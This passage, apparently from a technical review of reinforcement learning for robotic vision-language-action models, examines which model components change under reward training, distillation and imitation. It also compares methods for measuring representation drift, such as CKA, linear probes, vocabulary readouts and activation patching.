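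They then tested which weight changes mattered in the reward-trained models. On ManiSkill, π0.5 succeeded 42.2% of the time before reinforcement learning and 89.1% afterwards. When they kept the new timestep modules but restored the earlier attention and feed-forward weights, it still reached 87.5%. With the old timestep modules and the new attention and feed-forward weights, it reached only 49.4%. Results for π0.5 were similar on the other benchmarks, though the gap was smaller on LIBERO. GR00T N1.5 was an exception, reaching only 61.3% with the new timestep modules alone, compared with 90.3% for the fully trained model.

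Online updates appear to lie in a small number of directions mostly because of the sampling schedule for $\tau$, so this is not evidence that reward is inherently gentler than imitation. Imitation trains the expert at every value of $\tau$ between 0 and 1, whereas online training uses only the few values needed to generate actions. When Oh and colleagues restricted imitation to those values, its updates also became low-rank.

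Their result helps explain why Chen and colleagues found no evident benefit from training the backbone. If a few corrections to the timing of denoising recover most of the gain on these benchmarks, better visual or language features can add little more. This explanation applies to tasks that the supervised policy already performs some of the time, but it may not hold where the robot fails because it selects the wrong object.

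### Flow policy optimisation and newer methods

Flow policy optimisation avoids computing the likelihood. Chen and colleagues describe this method, by McAllister and colleagues (2025), as maximising an advantage-weighted ratio of the flow-matching loss. A lower flow loss on an action roughly means that the model is more likely to produce it, so a change in the loss can replace the change in probability:

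$$\hat{r} = \exp\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}^{\text{old}}(a) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}^{\text{new}}(a)\big).$$

If an update lowers the flow loss on a sampled action from 0.50 to 0.40, the ratio is 1.105, which counts in PPO as the action becoming about 10% more likely. The gradient of the PPO objective is the ordinary flow-loss gradient scaled by the advantage and the ratio. It follows the same path through the model, so the choice of objective does not determine which weights train. If a stop-gradient blocked the flow-loss gradient from reaching the backbone during imitation, it also blocks the PPO gradient as long as it is left in place.

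Some methods from 2026 change other parts of the procedure. *dVLA-RL* extends policy gradients to models that generate discrete tokens by gradual denoising. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* modifies GRPO for the token version of OpenVLA-OFT and reports an average success rate of 68.6% on seven RoboTwin tasks, versus 65.0% with standard GRPO. Most of the gain is in starting conditions outside the training set. Both papers' results measure control and don't show how much the backbone changed. *eRLT* (2026) describes training around a frozen base VLA, as do several other recent methods.

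### Does open fine-tuning drop the recipe first?

Most of these pipelines run supervised fine-tuning with public code before they start reinforcement learning. For π0.5, that code includes only part of the original training recipe. A public copy of the documentation for Physical Intelligence's *openpi* says that the company trained π0.5 with knowledge insulation, but that the repository supports only the flow-matching head for training and inference. Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05)*, the model card for the LeRobot version, lists the same limit and adds that Physical Intelligence did not release the components for action tokens or subtask prediction. RLinf, whose software Chen and colleagues used, describes its own version of π0.5 as having a flow-matching head and says that supervised fine-tuning is usually the first stage, before reinforcement learning.

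Without action tokens, one of the main parts of knowledge insulation is missing. If the code keeps the stop-gradient, the backbone's weights stay as they were in the released checkpoint, even if the settings list them as trainable. Otherwise, the flow loss trains the backbone directly.

The second case applies to LeRobot, since Choghari and colleagues had to add insulation themselves. It probably also applies to Chen and colleagues' π0.5, because they say they fine-tuned the entire model following Physical Intelligence's official settings. That wording is indirect evidence, and they do not mention a stop-gradient. They list no captioning or question-answering data for this stage.

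Dropping the recipe at this stage does not necessarily damage the model, because the expert in the released checkpoint is already trained. The risk to the model's language ability comes from the narrow data. Chen and colleagues did not compare the backbone before and after this stage.

In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, the backbone after reinforcement learning is identical to the backbone after supervised fine-tuning. Any difference between its representations and those of the released π0.5 therefore comes entirely from supervised fine-tuning. A study that compared only the released checkpoint with the final policy could easily misattribute that difference to reinforcement learning.

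## Which methods keep the backbone fixed, and what happens when the gains are copied back?

In its main experiments, πRL freezes the vision-language model but trains an action expert with 300 million parameters. Other methods train much smaller components, such as an output network or a separate policy that adjusts the VLA's actions. But some of these methods later fine-tune the VLA on the successful attempts from reinforcement learning, which updates the backbone.

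### Training only the action head

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ConRFT*, train VLAs on a real robot arm with the image encoders and transformer frozen. Only a critic and the action head learn. The head is a small network that turns random noise into an action, using the backbone's features as input. The critic $Q$ scores the head's actions, and training changes the head to raise that score:

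$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} - \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)\big].$$

Training starts offline on 20 to 30 demonstrations, with $\beta = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$. It continues online on the robot's attempts and on corrections from a person who can take over, with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\eta = 1$. The gradient of the score passes through the action into the head and updates only the head.

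On eight tasks, such as putting bread in a toaster and inserting a wheel into a chair base, the average success rate rose from 39.4% after the offline stage to 96.3%. The online stage took 15 to 90 minutes per task on one NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card. The training data included human corrections, so reward alone does not explain the gain.

Freezing failed in the imitation experiments of Driess and colleagues, but here the backbone had probably already learned the necessary features from robot data. A head can use only the information in the features it receives. If a cup in two positions a centimetre apart produces identical features, any head will reach for the same place in both cases. Predicting robot movements trains a model to encode that difference much more than captioning web images does.

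The main model in *ConRFT*, Octo-small, is a compact policy that had already been trained on large amounts of robot data. It isn't built on a large vision-language model, but Chen, Tian and colleagues also tested two VLAs that are. One used PaliGemma, the same VLM as in the study by Driess and colleagues. Training only this model's action head raised its average success on three tasks from 51.7% to 100%. The tasks also varied little, with objects starting within a range of 2 or 3 cm, so the features had to distinguish few situations.

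*Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the choice of model. It argues that an image encoder trained on question answering may miss details such as an object's exact position, so it starts from a VLA whose earlier training had updated the encoder. The recipe then freezes the encoder and most of the language model's weights. The paper presents the benefit as a hypothesis.

### Correcting the VLA's actions from outside

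A residual policy leaves the whole VLA frozen, including its action head, and learns a correction to its output. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, call their version PLD ("Probe, Learn, Distill"). The robot executes

$$\bar a = a_b + a_\delta, \qquad a_\delta \in [-\xi, \xi],$$

where $a_b$ is the VLA's action and $a_\delta$ the correction. With $w$ for the residual policy's weights, and leaving out a term that encourages exploration, the update follows

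$$\nabla_w\, Q(s,\bar a) = \frac{\partial Q}{\partial \bar a}\,\frac{\partial a_\delta}{\partial w}.$$

The residual policy takes the VLA's action as a fixed input. It has its own small image encoder, so it doesn't depend on the VLA's features.

Xiao and colleagues train one specialist per task. They first collect 50 successful attempts by the VLA to prepare the critic, then let the residual policy explore around the VLA's behaviour. They report success above 95% on each of more than 120 simulated tasks. The bound $\xi$ needs tuning, because large corrections destabilise early training and small ones limit the final success rate. They recommend 0.5 for LIBERO and 0.1 for SimplerEnv, another simulated benchmark.

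Even with the backbone intact, the combined system may not follow instructions. A specialist trained only to open a drawer may push the arm towards the drawer when the instruction names a cup. If the VLA reaches for the wrong object, the specialist's small correction may not be enough to redirect it. Both are inferences from the design, since Xiao and colleagues did not test specialists under other instructions.

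Some methods that edit actions do not freeze the VLA. Xiao and colleagues describe an earlier method, EXPO, as training the base policy alongside the edits, and *EXPO-FT* (2026) uses a VLA as the actor that learns online. The residual method BEE keeps its VLA frozen, according to the review *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026). BEE uses the consistency of human corrections to limit what the residual policy may learn. Across three real tasks and one simulated task, it reached 91.2% success, compared with 57.5% for a reinforcement-learning baseline with the same amount of online data. The review does not describe the baseline as a version with a trainable backbone, so the gap is not evidence for or against freezing.

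### Choosing the noise

*Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces DSRL, which trains a small policy to choose the starting noise for a diffusion or flow-matching policy. Given an observation $o$ and noise $w$, the robot executes $a = F(o, w)$, where $F$ is the frozen policy's denoising process. DSRL treats $F$ as part of the environment and $w$ as the small policy's action.

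Suppose a shirt-folding policy grasps the collar when a noise value is positive and the sleeve when it is negative, so it chooses each about half the time. If the collar works better, DSRL can learn to supply positive values and make the policy grasp the collar every time, without changing the original policy's weights. DSRL cannot produce a hem grasp if no noise value leads to one.

The method needs only forward passes through the frozen policy, so no gradient reaches the backbone. It also avoids backpropagating through many denoising steps, which is slow and numerically unstable.

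The search is harder for VLAs because they generate long chunks. A chunk of 50 commands with 14 values each starts from 700 noise values. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) reports that DSRL fails when applied directly to action spaces as large as those of VLAs. DSRL works around this by repeating the same noise along the chunk, which would leave 14 values to choose in this example. However, the repeated noise no longer resembles the independent noise used in pre-training, and it removes variation over time. The paper's alternative is to search for one fixed noise vector that works well in every situation, which requires no new network.

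### Small actors and critics on frozen features

Some methods from 2026 place a small actor and critic beside a frozen VLA and give them some of its internal features. In *eRLT*, the actor and the VLA produce each action chunk together. The robot's attempts go into a replay buffer, which stores past experience so that training can reuse it many times. The features can come from different layers and tokens of the VLA, and the choice affects how well online learning works. Because the VLA is frozen, the small networks depend on features taken from where it already represents the information they need.

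According to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, *RL Token* first adapts the VLA to expose a compact summary of its features, then freezes it for online learning. Freezing preserves the adapted model, which may differ from the original, so a study of drift would have to measure the adaptation separately from the reinforcement learning that follows.

A frozen backbone also saves computation. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Vision-Language-Action Model with Online Reinforcement Learning*, pass each camera image through their VLM once, store the resulting features and train on those. If the VLM were being trained, the stored features would go out of date. Even a frozen image encoder can be too slow to use for a critic, which is the reason *EXPO-FT* gives for not sharing the VLA's encoder between its actor and critic.

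### How distillation changes the backbone

A specialist for each task is awkward to deploy, and it can't use the VLA's knowledge to handle new objects. Several methods therefore distil the specialists' behaviour into the VLA by recording successful attempts and fine-tuning the VLA to imitate them. *RLDG* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this without using the VLA in reinforcement learning at all. It trains a small policy for each task, starting from 20 demonstrations, until every policy succeeds consistently. It then fine-tunes OpenVLA or Octo on the policies' recordings.

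Guo and colleagues' method, iRe-VLA, alternates between reinforcement learning and supervised training. Their model adds an action head to BLIP-2, a VLM with three billion parameters. For each new task, reinforcement learning trains the action head and a critic head while the VLM stays frozen. A supervised stage then trains the action head and low-rank adapters in the VLM. The next task starts from the resulting model, so changes to the VLM can accumulate, unlike in RECAP, which returns to the pre-trained checkpoint.

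| Method | What reward trains | What later supervised training updates | Data for the supervised stage | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConRFT | Action head and critic | No later stage | None | One RTX A6000 |
| iRe-VLA | Action head and critic head | Low-rank adapters in the VLM, and the action head | Original demonstrations and successful attempts | One RTX 4090 for reinforcement learning, four A100s for supervised training |
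| RLDG | Separate task policies | Rank-32 adapters on every linear layer of OpenVLA; full fine-tuning of Octo | Successful attempts by the task policies, plus human demonstrations in one assembly task | One RTX 4090 for 3 to 5 hours of fine-tuning |
| PLD | Residual policy and critic | Rank-32 adapters in OpenVLA or π0 | Successful attempts that the VLA begins and the specialist finishes | Eight L40s for fine-tuning |

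OpenVLA has no action expert, so the adapters change the backbone. For π0, Xiao and colleagues report the adapters' rank but not their location. None of the three distillation papers mentions web data or a stop-gradient in the supervised stage. The old demonstrations in iRe-VLA's mixture help preserve earlier robot skills but do not replace web data.

The residual method shows most directly how the protection ends. Suppose the VLA's action is 0.30 and the specialist corrects it by −0.08, so the robot executes 0.22. During reinforcement learning the backbone receives no gradient. When distillation begins, the VLA still predicts 0.30 in that situation, but the recorded target is 0.22. With a squared-error loss on the prediction $\mu$, the derivative is

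$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \mu}\,\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu - \bar a)^2\Big|_{\mu = a_b} = a_b - (a_b + a_\delta) = -a_\delta = 0.08 .$$

The error that supervised training now backpropagates through the VLA is exactly the correction that reinforcement learning kept outside it. OpenVLA and π0 use other losses, but those also push the model from its old action towards the corrected one. This is the data route with a delay, since the frozen stage protects the backbone only until someone fine-tunes the backbone on recordings from that stage.

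In iRe-VLA, the first gradients probably differ because the supervised stage starts with the action head just trained by reinforcement learning, which already closely matches the actions in the new attempts. More of the early error may come from old demonstrations that this head no longer reproduces.

In *RLDG*, Xu, Li and colleagues took human demonstrations of an insertion task and replaced the recorded actions with those that a reward-trained policy would have chosen, leaving the camera images unchanged. Fine-tuning on the relabelled data closed most of the performance gap between fine-tuning on human demonstrations and fine-tuning on the policy's own attempts. Most of the benefit that fine-tuning passes to the VLA therefore comes from better actions, which exist only because the policy was trained with reward.

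Distillation can also pass unwanted behaviors to the VLA. The task policies in *RLDG* learned to finish quickly because their objective rewarded earlier success more. After distillation, the fine-tuned policies sometimes released an object too soon, and it bounced out of the bowl.

### Does distilled behaviour generalise?

The results on control favour distillation. With training sets of equal size, OpenVLA succeeded in all 20 trials of the assembly task when the insertion data came from a reward-trained policy, compared with 12 of 20 when all the data came from people. On four types of connector absent from its fine-tuning data, it succeeded in 73 of 80 trials, compared with 49 for the best single-task policy. Copying the behaviour into a large pretrained model thus added some generality that the single-task policies lacked.

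Xiao and colleagues examined generalisation to new tasks more systematically. They fine-tuned π0 on part of LIBERO-90, a suite of 90 simulated tasks, and evaluated it on all 90. The table gives success rates on the fine-tuning tasks before the slash and on the remaining tasks after it, averaged over four random selections of tasks.

| Share of tasks in the fine-tuning data | PLD data | Human demonstrations | Successful attempts by the original VLA |
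|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.1% / 24.4% | 79.6% / 21.4% | 52.3% / 5.6% |
| 30% | 96.8% / 25.9% | 82.9% / 24.0% | 19.8% / 1.5% |
| 60% | 87.2% / 28.3% | 82.9% / 28.6% | 50.6% / 6.2% |
| 80% | 86.4% / 26.8% | 80.3% / 25.6% | 42.3% / 3.1% |

On tasks outside the fine-tuning data, the model fine-tuned on PLD data performed about as well as the one fine-tuned on human demonstrations, so learning from reward-trained behaviour did not make the model visibly narrower than imitating people did. Both kinds of data could still have damaged the backbone, since the comparison did not measure its representations or language ability.

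Xiao and colleagues suggest that PLD data causes less forgetting because the VLA begins each recorded attempt, which keeps the data close to its usual behaviour. The last column fits this explanation poorly, because training on the original VLA's own successes gave the worst results on new tasks, even though those recordings should be closest to its usual behaviour. Closeness to the original policy is therefore not enough for good results on new tasks. The recordings may have covered too few situations, since they also gave poor results on familiar tasks.

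The closest thing to a language test was a real-robot experiment by Xiao and colleagues. They fine-tuned π0 to pick up a blue cube from a clear table, then asked it to pick up a red cube among clutter. It succeeded in 20 of 30 trials after training on PLD data and in 10 of 30 after training on human demonstrations. For the blue cube in clutter, the figures were 28 and 12. They do not say whether the red-cube scenes also contained a blue cube. If not, the robot could have succeeded while ignoring the colour in the instruction.

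### What a frozen backbone costs

Of the ConRFT, iRe-VLA, RLDG and PLD papers, only the iRe-VLA paper directly compares a frozen backbone with a trainable one, using the simulated benchmarks MetaWorld and Franka Kitchen. Guo and colleagues' baseline applies PPO to the whole VLA, including the VLM, and also trains on the old demonstrations after each task. The five-task averages below come from the individual results in their paper.

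| Tasks | Before reinforcement learning | PPO with a trainable VLM | iRe-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld, 25 original tasks | 83% | 69% | 83% |
| MetaWorld, five tasks practised with reward | 41% | 35% | 89% |
| MetaWorld, ten unseen tasks | 51% | 39% | 80% |
| Franka Kitchen, five tasks with demonstrations | 76% | 51% | 90% |

With a trainable VLM, reinforcement learning made the policy worse on average in every row, including on tasks it had already learned. Guo and colleagues think noisy gradients from reward damaged the VLM's pretrained representations, but they did not inspect those representations. Errors from an untrained critic may also have contributed, if the baseline, like iRe-VLA, starts each task with a new critic head on the VLM's features.

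The result does not show that training the backbone on reward must fail. VLA-RL improved OpenVLA by training adapters, and with a lower learning rate, πRL's adapter run matched its frozen-backbone baseline. PPO may also have needed smaller updates in iRe-VLA's setting.

In an ablation, Guo and colleagues kept the VLM frozen in both stages and trained only the action head, and performance fell below that of the full method. They suggest that the head may be too small to express the new behaviour, or that the VLM may learn better features from the new robot data. The best results came from freezing the VLM during reinforcement learning and then training it by imitation, which removes the protection that freezing gave it.

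The other three papers do not report this comparison. Chen, Tian and colleagues list the frozen backbone as a limitation of *ConRFT*, because it prevents the robot from improving its perception in unfamiliar scenes, and they suggest adding adapters. Xiao and colleagues justify freezing partly by the memory it saves, citing up to 62.5 GB per graphics card for fine-tuning OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO with a batch size of eight. Guo and colleagues had no trainable-backbone baseline for their real robot because training the backbone exceeded the capacity of their local machine. About an hour of reinforcement learning per new object with the VLM frozen, followed by the supervised stage, raised their robot's success at picking up eggplants and carrots from 35% to 80%. Success with objects absent from both stages rose from 37% to 61%.

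## How can movement away from language be measured?

Guo and colleagues suspected that reward had damaged their model's pretrained representations, but they measured only how often the robot succeeded. Success rate can't show whether this happened, because "moving away from language" can mean four different changes. Training may change the backbone's weights. It may change the backbone's activations on a fixed set of images and instructions, which is called representation drift. The model may lose vision-language ability, such as answering questions about a picture. Or the robot may lose language following and do the same thing whatever the instruction says. Weights and activations can change without any loss of vision-language ability or language following, and language following can be lost even when the backbone hasn't changed.

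### A rotation that changes no behaviour

Suppose a layer represents a spoon as $(1, 0)$ and a fork as $(0, 1)$, and the next layer treats the first number as evidence for "spoon" and the second as evidence for "fork". Training then turns the whole feature space a quarter turn clockwise. The spoon becomes $(0, -1)$ and the fork becomes $(1, 0)$. If the next layer's weights $W$ turn with the features, nothing downstream changes. With $R$ for the rotation and $h$ for the features,

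$$h' = Rh, \qquad W' = WR^{\top}, \qquad W'h' = WR^{\top}Rh = Wh .$$

The weights and activations are now different, but the model gives the same answers and the robot moves in the same way. Real training is unlikely to produce such complete compensation, because many parts of a transformer use the same features and all of them would have to adjust. Partial compensation is plausible, though, and a measure that wrongly indicates movement away from language when compensation is complete may also mislead when it is partial.

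If the backbone is frozen, as in πRL's main experiments, the action expert could learn to ignore the instruction and every measure of the backbone would still show no change.

Distance in weights is also a poor proxy for distance in activations. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (Dalal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a VLM with half a billion parameters on robot demonstrations and tests several ways of keeping it near its starting point. Plain imitation scored 61.0% on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with altered instructions, objects and positions. Moving the trained weights part of the way back towards the original gave 61.8% or 59.0%, depending on how far they moved. Penalising the size of the adapter weights gave 62.4%. "Anchoring", an extra loss that penalises the layer-by-layer distance between the model's activations and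 those of a frozen copy, gave the best result, 68.1%.

### Comparing activations: centred kernel alignment

Researchers usually measure drift with linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). They run the same $n$ inputs through two checkpoints and store one layer's activations in two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each input and a column for each feature. After subtracting each column's mean (marked by a tilde), they compute

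$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|\tilde{Y}^{\top}\tilde{X}\|_F^2}{\|\tilde{X}^{\top}\tilde{X}\|_F\;\|\tilde{Y}^{\top}\tilde{Y}\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It depends on which inputs sit near which others, so rotating the features or scaling them all by the same factor leaves it at 1. CKA therefore passes the spoon-and-fork test.

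CKA still does not measure how much knowledge survives. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated features, the layout of the scene with a standard deviation of 3 and the colour of the named object with a standard deviation of 1. If training erases the colour feature completely, the robot could no longer tell a green mug from a pink one, yet CKA is $9/\sqrt{82} = 0.994$. If training instead multiplies the colour feature by 10, CKA falls to 0.20, although no information is lost and the next layer can recover the original feature by dividing by 10.

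CKA can also be misleadingly high when there are fewer inputs than feature dimensions. Every input is then about equally far from every other, so even unrelated random features can score close to 1. Shuffling the rows of one matrix tests for this, because the score should fall if the similarity depends on matching inputs. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports this test on two layers of π0.5's action expert. CKA was 0.79 with matched inputs and 0.02 with shuffled ones, so the similarity was real.

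*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren et al., 2026) used CKA to compare three stages of π0.5 and OpenVLA: the original VLM, the pretrained VLA and the VLA after fine-tuning on LIBERO. Activations were averaged separately over the image tokens, the text tokens and both together. In π0.5, the text representations drifted most. In OpenVLA, they stayed fairly stable, while the image and combined representations changed more. The paper cautions that CKA is not an absolute score of language understanding and that its values depend on the dataset and on how the tokens are averaged. It includes no shuffled control. Its drift score is also a mean over layers, which can hide a collapse in a single layer. For example, if 31 of 32 layers score 1 and the last scores 0.34, the mean is 0.98.

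### Old probes and new ones

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property from a layer's activations. In the spoon-and-fork case, a probe fitted before the rotation might subtract the second number from the first and output "spoon" when the result is positive. After the rotation, it gives $0-(-1) = 1$ for the spoon and $1 - 0 = 1$ for the fork, so it classifies both as spoons. A probe retrained on the new activations separates them perfectly.

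If a probe trained before fine-tuning fails afterward but a retrained one works, the information has moved. If both fail, the information may be lost, or it may remain in a form that a linear classifier can't read. A study needs both probes to identify movement, because retrained probes alone can't show it and old probes alone can't distinguish it from loss.

One weakness of retrained probes is that they can learn whatever happens to predict the answer in their training data. Dalal and colleagues trained probes to recognise which of six directions the robot should move in, using 8,000 samples from one LIBERO suite. Imitation training raised probe accuracy on that suite from 43.8% to 86.0%. On a different suite, accuracy went from 22.8% to 21.4%, not far above the 17% expected from guessing among six equally common directions. Much of the information the probe used after imitation training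 seems to have been specific to familiar scenes.

A weak readout can also make useful features seem uninformative. *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (2026) describes training only an action head on a frozen VLM. The features were almost unusable when the head was a small multilayer network. A stronger diffusion-based head achieved some control with the same features, but performance stayed limited.

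Another measure, nearest-neighbour retrieval, looks up similar recorded situations by the distances between their features, so it is sensitive to changes in those distances. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on LIBERO made the backbone's features better for retrieval in five of eight VLAs, and in seven of eight on a version of the benchmark with visual and other disturbances. For π0, however, retrieval success fell from 86.9% to 17.9%. Its features may have lost information about the task, or some irrelevant feature may have grown large enough to dominate the distances.

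### Reading activations as words

A language model ends with a matrix that turns its last activations into a score for every word in its vocabulary. Applying that matrix to an earlier layer gives a rough reading of what the layer represents:

$$p(\text{word} \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_{\text{vocab}}\,\mathrm{norm}(h)\big).$$

The method needs no training data, but it assumes that the earlier layer uses roughly the same directions for words as the last layer. In the rotated example, the method decodes the fork's features $(1, 0)$ as "spoon", even though later layers undo the rotation and the model would still name the fork correctly.

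Action training does little to keep those directions fixed. In the π models, the vocabulary matrix has no influence on the continuous actions. If the flow loss alone trains the backbone, nothing pushes its activations to stay readable as words. Continuing to train with a text loss would do so, at least for the words it covers.

One fix is to learn a mapping from the new activations to the old vocabulary. Dalal and colleagues put a trainable matrix in front of the frozen vocabulary matrix to train their model to name the direction of its next movement. If used to inspect a model instead, a learned mapping would have the same weakness as a retrained probe, because it can learn the answer from its own training examples.

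### Asking questions and changing the instruction

Visual question answering tests ability more directly. Dalal and colleagues tracked their model on GQA, a benchmark of questions about objects, attributes and spatial relations in pictures. Trained with plain imitation, the model lost 94% of its original accuracy within 10,000 steps. With anchoring plus the direction-naming task, it kept about 65%. The plain-imitation model was still a better robot policy than one with a frozen backbone, which scored 43.1% on LIBERO-PRO.

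A VLA can score low without having lost knowledge. Shi and colleagues point out that it may no longer produce answers in the expected format. After weeks of emitting action tokens, a model might respond to "What colour is the mug?" with a movement. Comparing the model's scores for the permitted answers, instead of having it write freely, removes part of this problem, but the vocabulary mismatch remains.

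The decisive test for a robot is whether it acts on the words in its instructions, and many benchmarks test this badly. Rewording an instruction doesn't change the correct action, so a policy that ignores language altogether passes. In Dalal and colleagues' tests, plain imitation succeeded in 91.1% of trials with reworded instructions, despite the damage to its text representations. Their reimplementation of knowledge insulation with web data succeeded in 53.6%, although their co-trained model preserved the original text geometry about as well as a frozen backbone did. The 53.6% score reflects poor robot control at least as much as poor language understanding.

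Swapped instructions are more informative. On a real arm, Dalal and colleagues trained a policy with a larger VLM to pick up a green mug, then asked for a pink one that was also on the table. The policy picked up the green mug in 90% of 20 trials. With anchoring and direction naming, it picked up the pink mug every time but placed it correctly in only 40% of trials. They take the first policy's failure to pick up the pink mug as a sign that training had erased colour from the backbone. The behaviour alone doesn't establish this, because every demonstration of the task named the green mug, so the policy never needed the colour word and may have learned to ignore it. A colour probe on the backbone would help to distinguish the two explanations.

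Shi and colleagues replaced object names in LIBERO instructions. Success fell from 75% to 30% when "frypan" replaced "moka pot", but other replacements had little effect. A fall in success shows that the words influence the robot. Determining whether the robot followed them requires a record of which object it reached for.

### The grounding study of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, an October 2026 preprint by Theodor Wulff and Angelo Cangelosi at the University of Manchester, looks for the places inside the action expert where an instruction takes effect. They drew 10,000 time steps from recorded demonstrations of LIBERO's long tasks and corrupted the instructions in five ways: swapping in synonyms, using more general words ("fruit" for "apple"), reversing directions ("left" for "right"), naming objects absent from the scene, or deleting the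 instruction.

Their main tool is activation patching. They run the model once with the correct instruction and store its activations, then run it with the corrupted one. In a third run, also with the corrupted instruction, they replace the activation $a_\ell$ at one layer $\ell$ with the stored value and see how the flow loss changes:

$$\text{effect}(\ell) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}\big(a_\ell \leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{correct}}\big) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}\big(a_\ell^{\text{corrupted}}\big).$$

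A large change means the layer carries information from the instruction that affects the predicted action. Measuring this change takes a separate run for every layer and position, so all the effects were first estimated with attribution patching, which multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the loss. The estimate is accurate only if the loss responds almost linearly to the change in activation.

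In the estimates, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 both reacted most to instructions with reversed directions, and they also reacted strongly when the instruction was missing. Naming an object that wasn't in the scene made surprisingly little difference, and in GR00T it had almost the same effect as using a synonym. π0.5 was slightly more sensitive to changed verbs than to changed nouns, and the reverse was true of GR00T. The effects were concentrated in GR00T's early layers, while in π0.5 they appeared in the earliest layers, around layer 6, and after layer 12.

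Wulff and Cangelosi also computed CKA between activations under correct and corrupted instructions. In GR00T, reversing a direction in the instruction produced some of the largest estimated effects on the action but hardly changed CKA. This is a real example of the pattern in the colour example above, where a small feature has large consequences.

The shortcut was reliable only for GR00T, where its estimates correlated with true patching effects at 0.946. For π0.5 the correlation was 0.089, which is indistinguishable from zero. With reversed directions, the estimates for several π0.5 layers were close to zero or slightly positive, while actual patching had a strongly negative effect. The layer-by-layer results for π0.5 are therefore less reliable than those for GR00T.

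The study measures how sensitive the models are to language, but not whether they use it correctly. Wulff and Cangelosi scored every prediction against the original demonstration, so a model that correctly followed "right" in place of "left" would show a higher loss. They didn't let the robot act on the altered instructions, and LIBERO's short, formulaic instructions and fixed scenes may make language largely unnecessary for predicting actions. They also patched only the expert and tested one checkpoint of each model. They describe both checkpoints as fine-tuned on LIBERO's long tasks and mention no reinforcement learning, so the results don't compare models before and after it.

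Shi and colleagues' experiments add something about the backbone's part in this. They blocked selected attention connections in a fine-tuned π0.5 and ran 200 episodes per suite. On LIBERO-Goal, stopping the expert from attending to the instruction's tokens left success at 96.5%, against 96.0% normally. Stopping the image and text tokens from attending to each other inside the backbone cut it to 11.5%. The natural reading is that the instruction reaches the expert largely through the image tokens, which have already absorbed it. If so, the text tokens, where π0.5 drifts most, aren't where the expert gets most of its instruction on that suite, and a drift measure restricted to them could miss the change that matters. (Blocking can itself behave oddly. On the suite of long tasks, the second block alone reduced success to zero, but both blocks together left it at 71.5%.)

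### How much does imitation change the backbone?

Any claim about reward training needs a baseline from imitation. Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Blind Your VLA*, measured one by fine-tuning OpenVLA on 1,400 simulated pick-and-place demonstrations, with rank-32 adapters on all linear layers. Before and after fine-tuning, they froze the model, averaged its features over the image patches and trained a new linear probe to sort pictures into 100 ImageNet categories. Accuracy fell from 79.88% to 77.48%. This 2.4-point drop is modest, though they call it substantial, and they give no error margin. When they added a loss that aligned the middle layers' features with those of a separate, frozen vision model, accuracy after fine-tuning was 82.13%, so imitation on robot data doesn't have to degrade visual features.

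| Measure | Model | Before imitation | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, retrained probe (Kachaev and colleagues) | OpenVLA | 79.88% | 77.48% |
| GQA accuracy relative to the original VLM (Dalal and colleagues) | VLM with 0.5 billion parameters | 100% | About 6% |
| CKA of text tokens with the original VLM, last layer (Dalal and colleagues) | Same | 1 | 0.34 |
| Retrieval on LIBERO (*How Much of Your VLA Is kNN*) | π0 | 86.9% | 17.9% |

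The first row starts from OpenVLA, which had already been trained on large-scale robot data, while the next two rows, from Dalal and colleagues, start from a VLM that had never produced an action. The first exposure to robot data may cause most of the damage, in which case later stages would appear to do little damage whatever method they used. Reinforcement learning normally starts from a model that has already learned to act, so the first row is the closer match, although it tests vision and not language.

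Kachaev and colleagues also report a much larger loss from Prismatic to OpenVLA, the VLA built from it. In their test, the model has to identify which of several boards shows a named symbol. Scores fell from 62% to 24% for public-information signs and from 62% to 32% for weather icons, but stayed at 69% for colours. Some of the gap may come from a difference in task, because the VLM answers a question about where the board is, while the VLA has to put a carrot on it. Their plots of overlapping word clusters in OpenVLA also suggest a loss, but they describe these plots as illustrative only.

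Studies have found the change at different depths. Dalal and colleagues found that similarity fell with depth and was lowest at the last layer. Grant and colleagues compared OpenVLA with the continuous-action OpenVLA-OFT and found that fine-tuning reshaped the final third of the backbone and left the rest intact. Four OFT models trained on different LIBERO suites had a CKA of 0.973 to 0.992 with one another at the last layer, so the kind of action head mattered more than the choice of tasks. Grant and colleagues used only 30 images per model, which may inflate CKA. Kachaev and colleagues got the best results from constraining the middle layers, though these need not be the layers that drift most.

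### Interpretability tools after reward training

Drift also matters to people who want to know what a robot's model represents. A developer might fit a probe that detects a human hand near the gripper and use it as a warning signal. If reward training later changes how the model represents hands, the probe may miss a hand or mistake a cup for one. The robot's success rate could rise throughout, so developers can't use it to tell whether the probe still works.

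Feature dictionaries have the same problem, because their labels can become wrong even when reconstruction error is low. A dictionary is usually built with a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large set of directions and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then label each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it. After the quarter turn in the earlier example, the fork's activation lies exactly on the direction labelled "spoon", so it is reconstructed without error but gets the wrong label. The change in the spoon's activation, now $(0, -1)$, is easier to detect, because a dictionary that only adds positive amounts of its directions can't reconstruct it.

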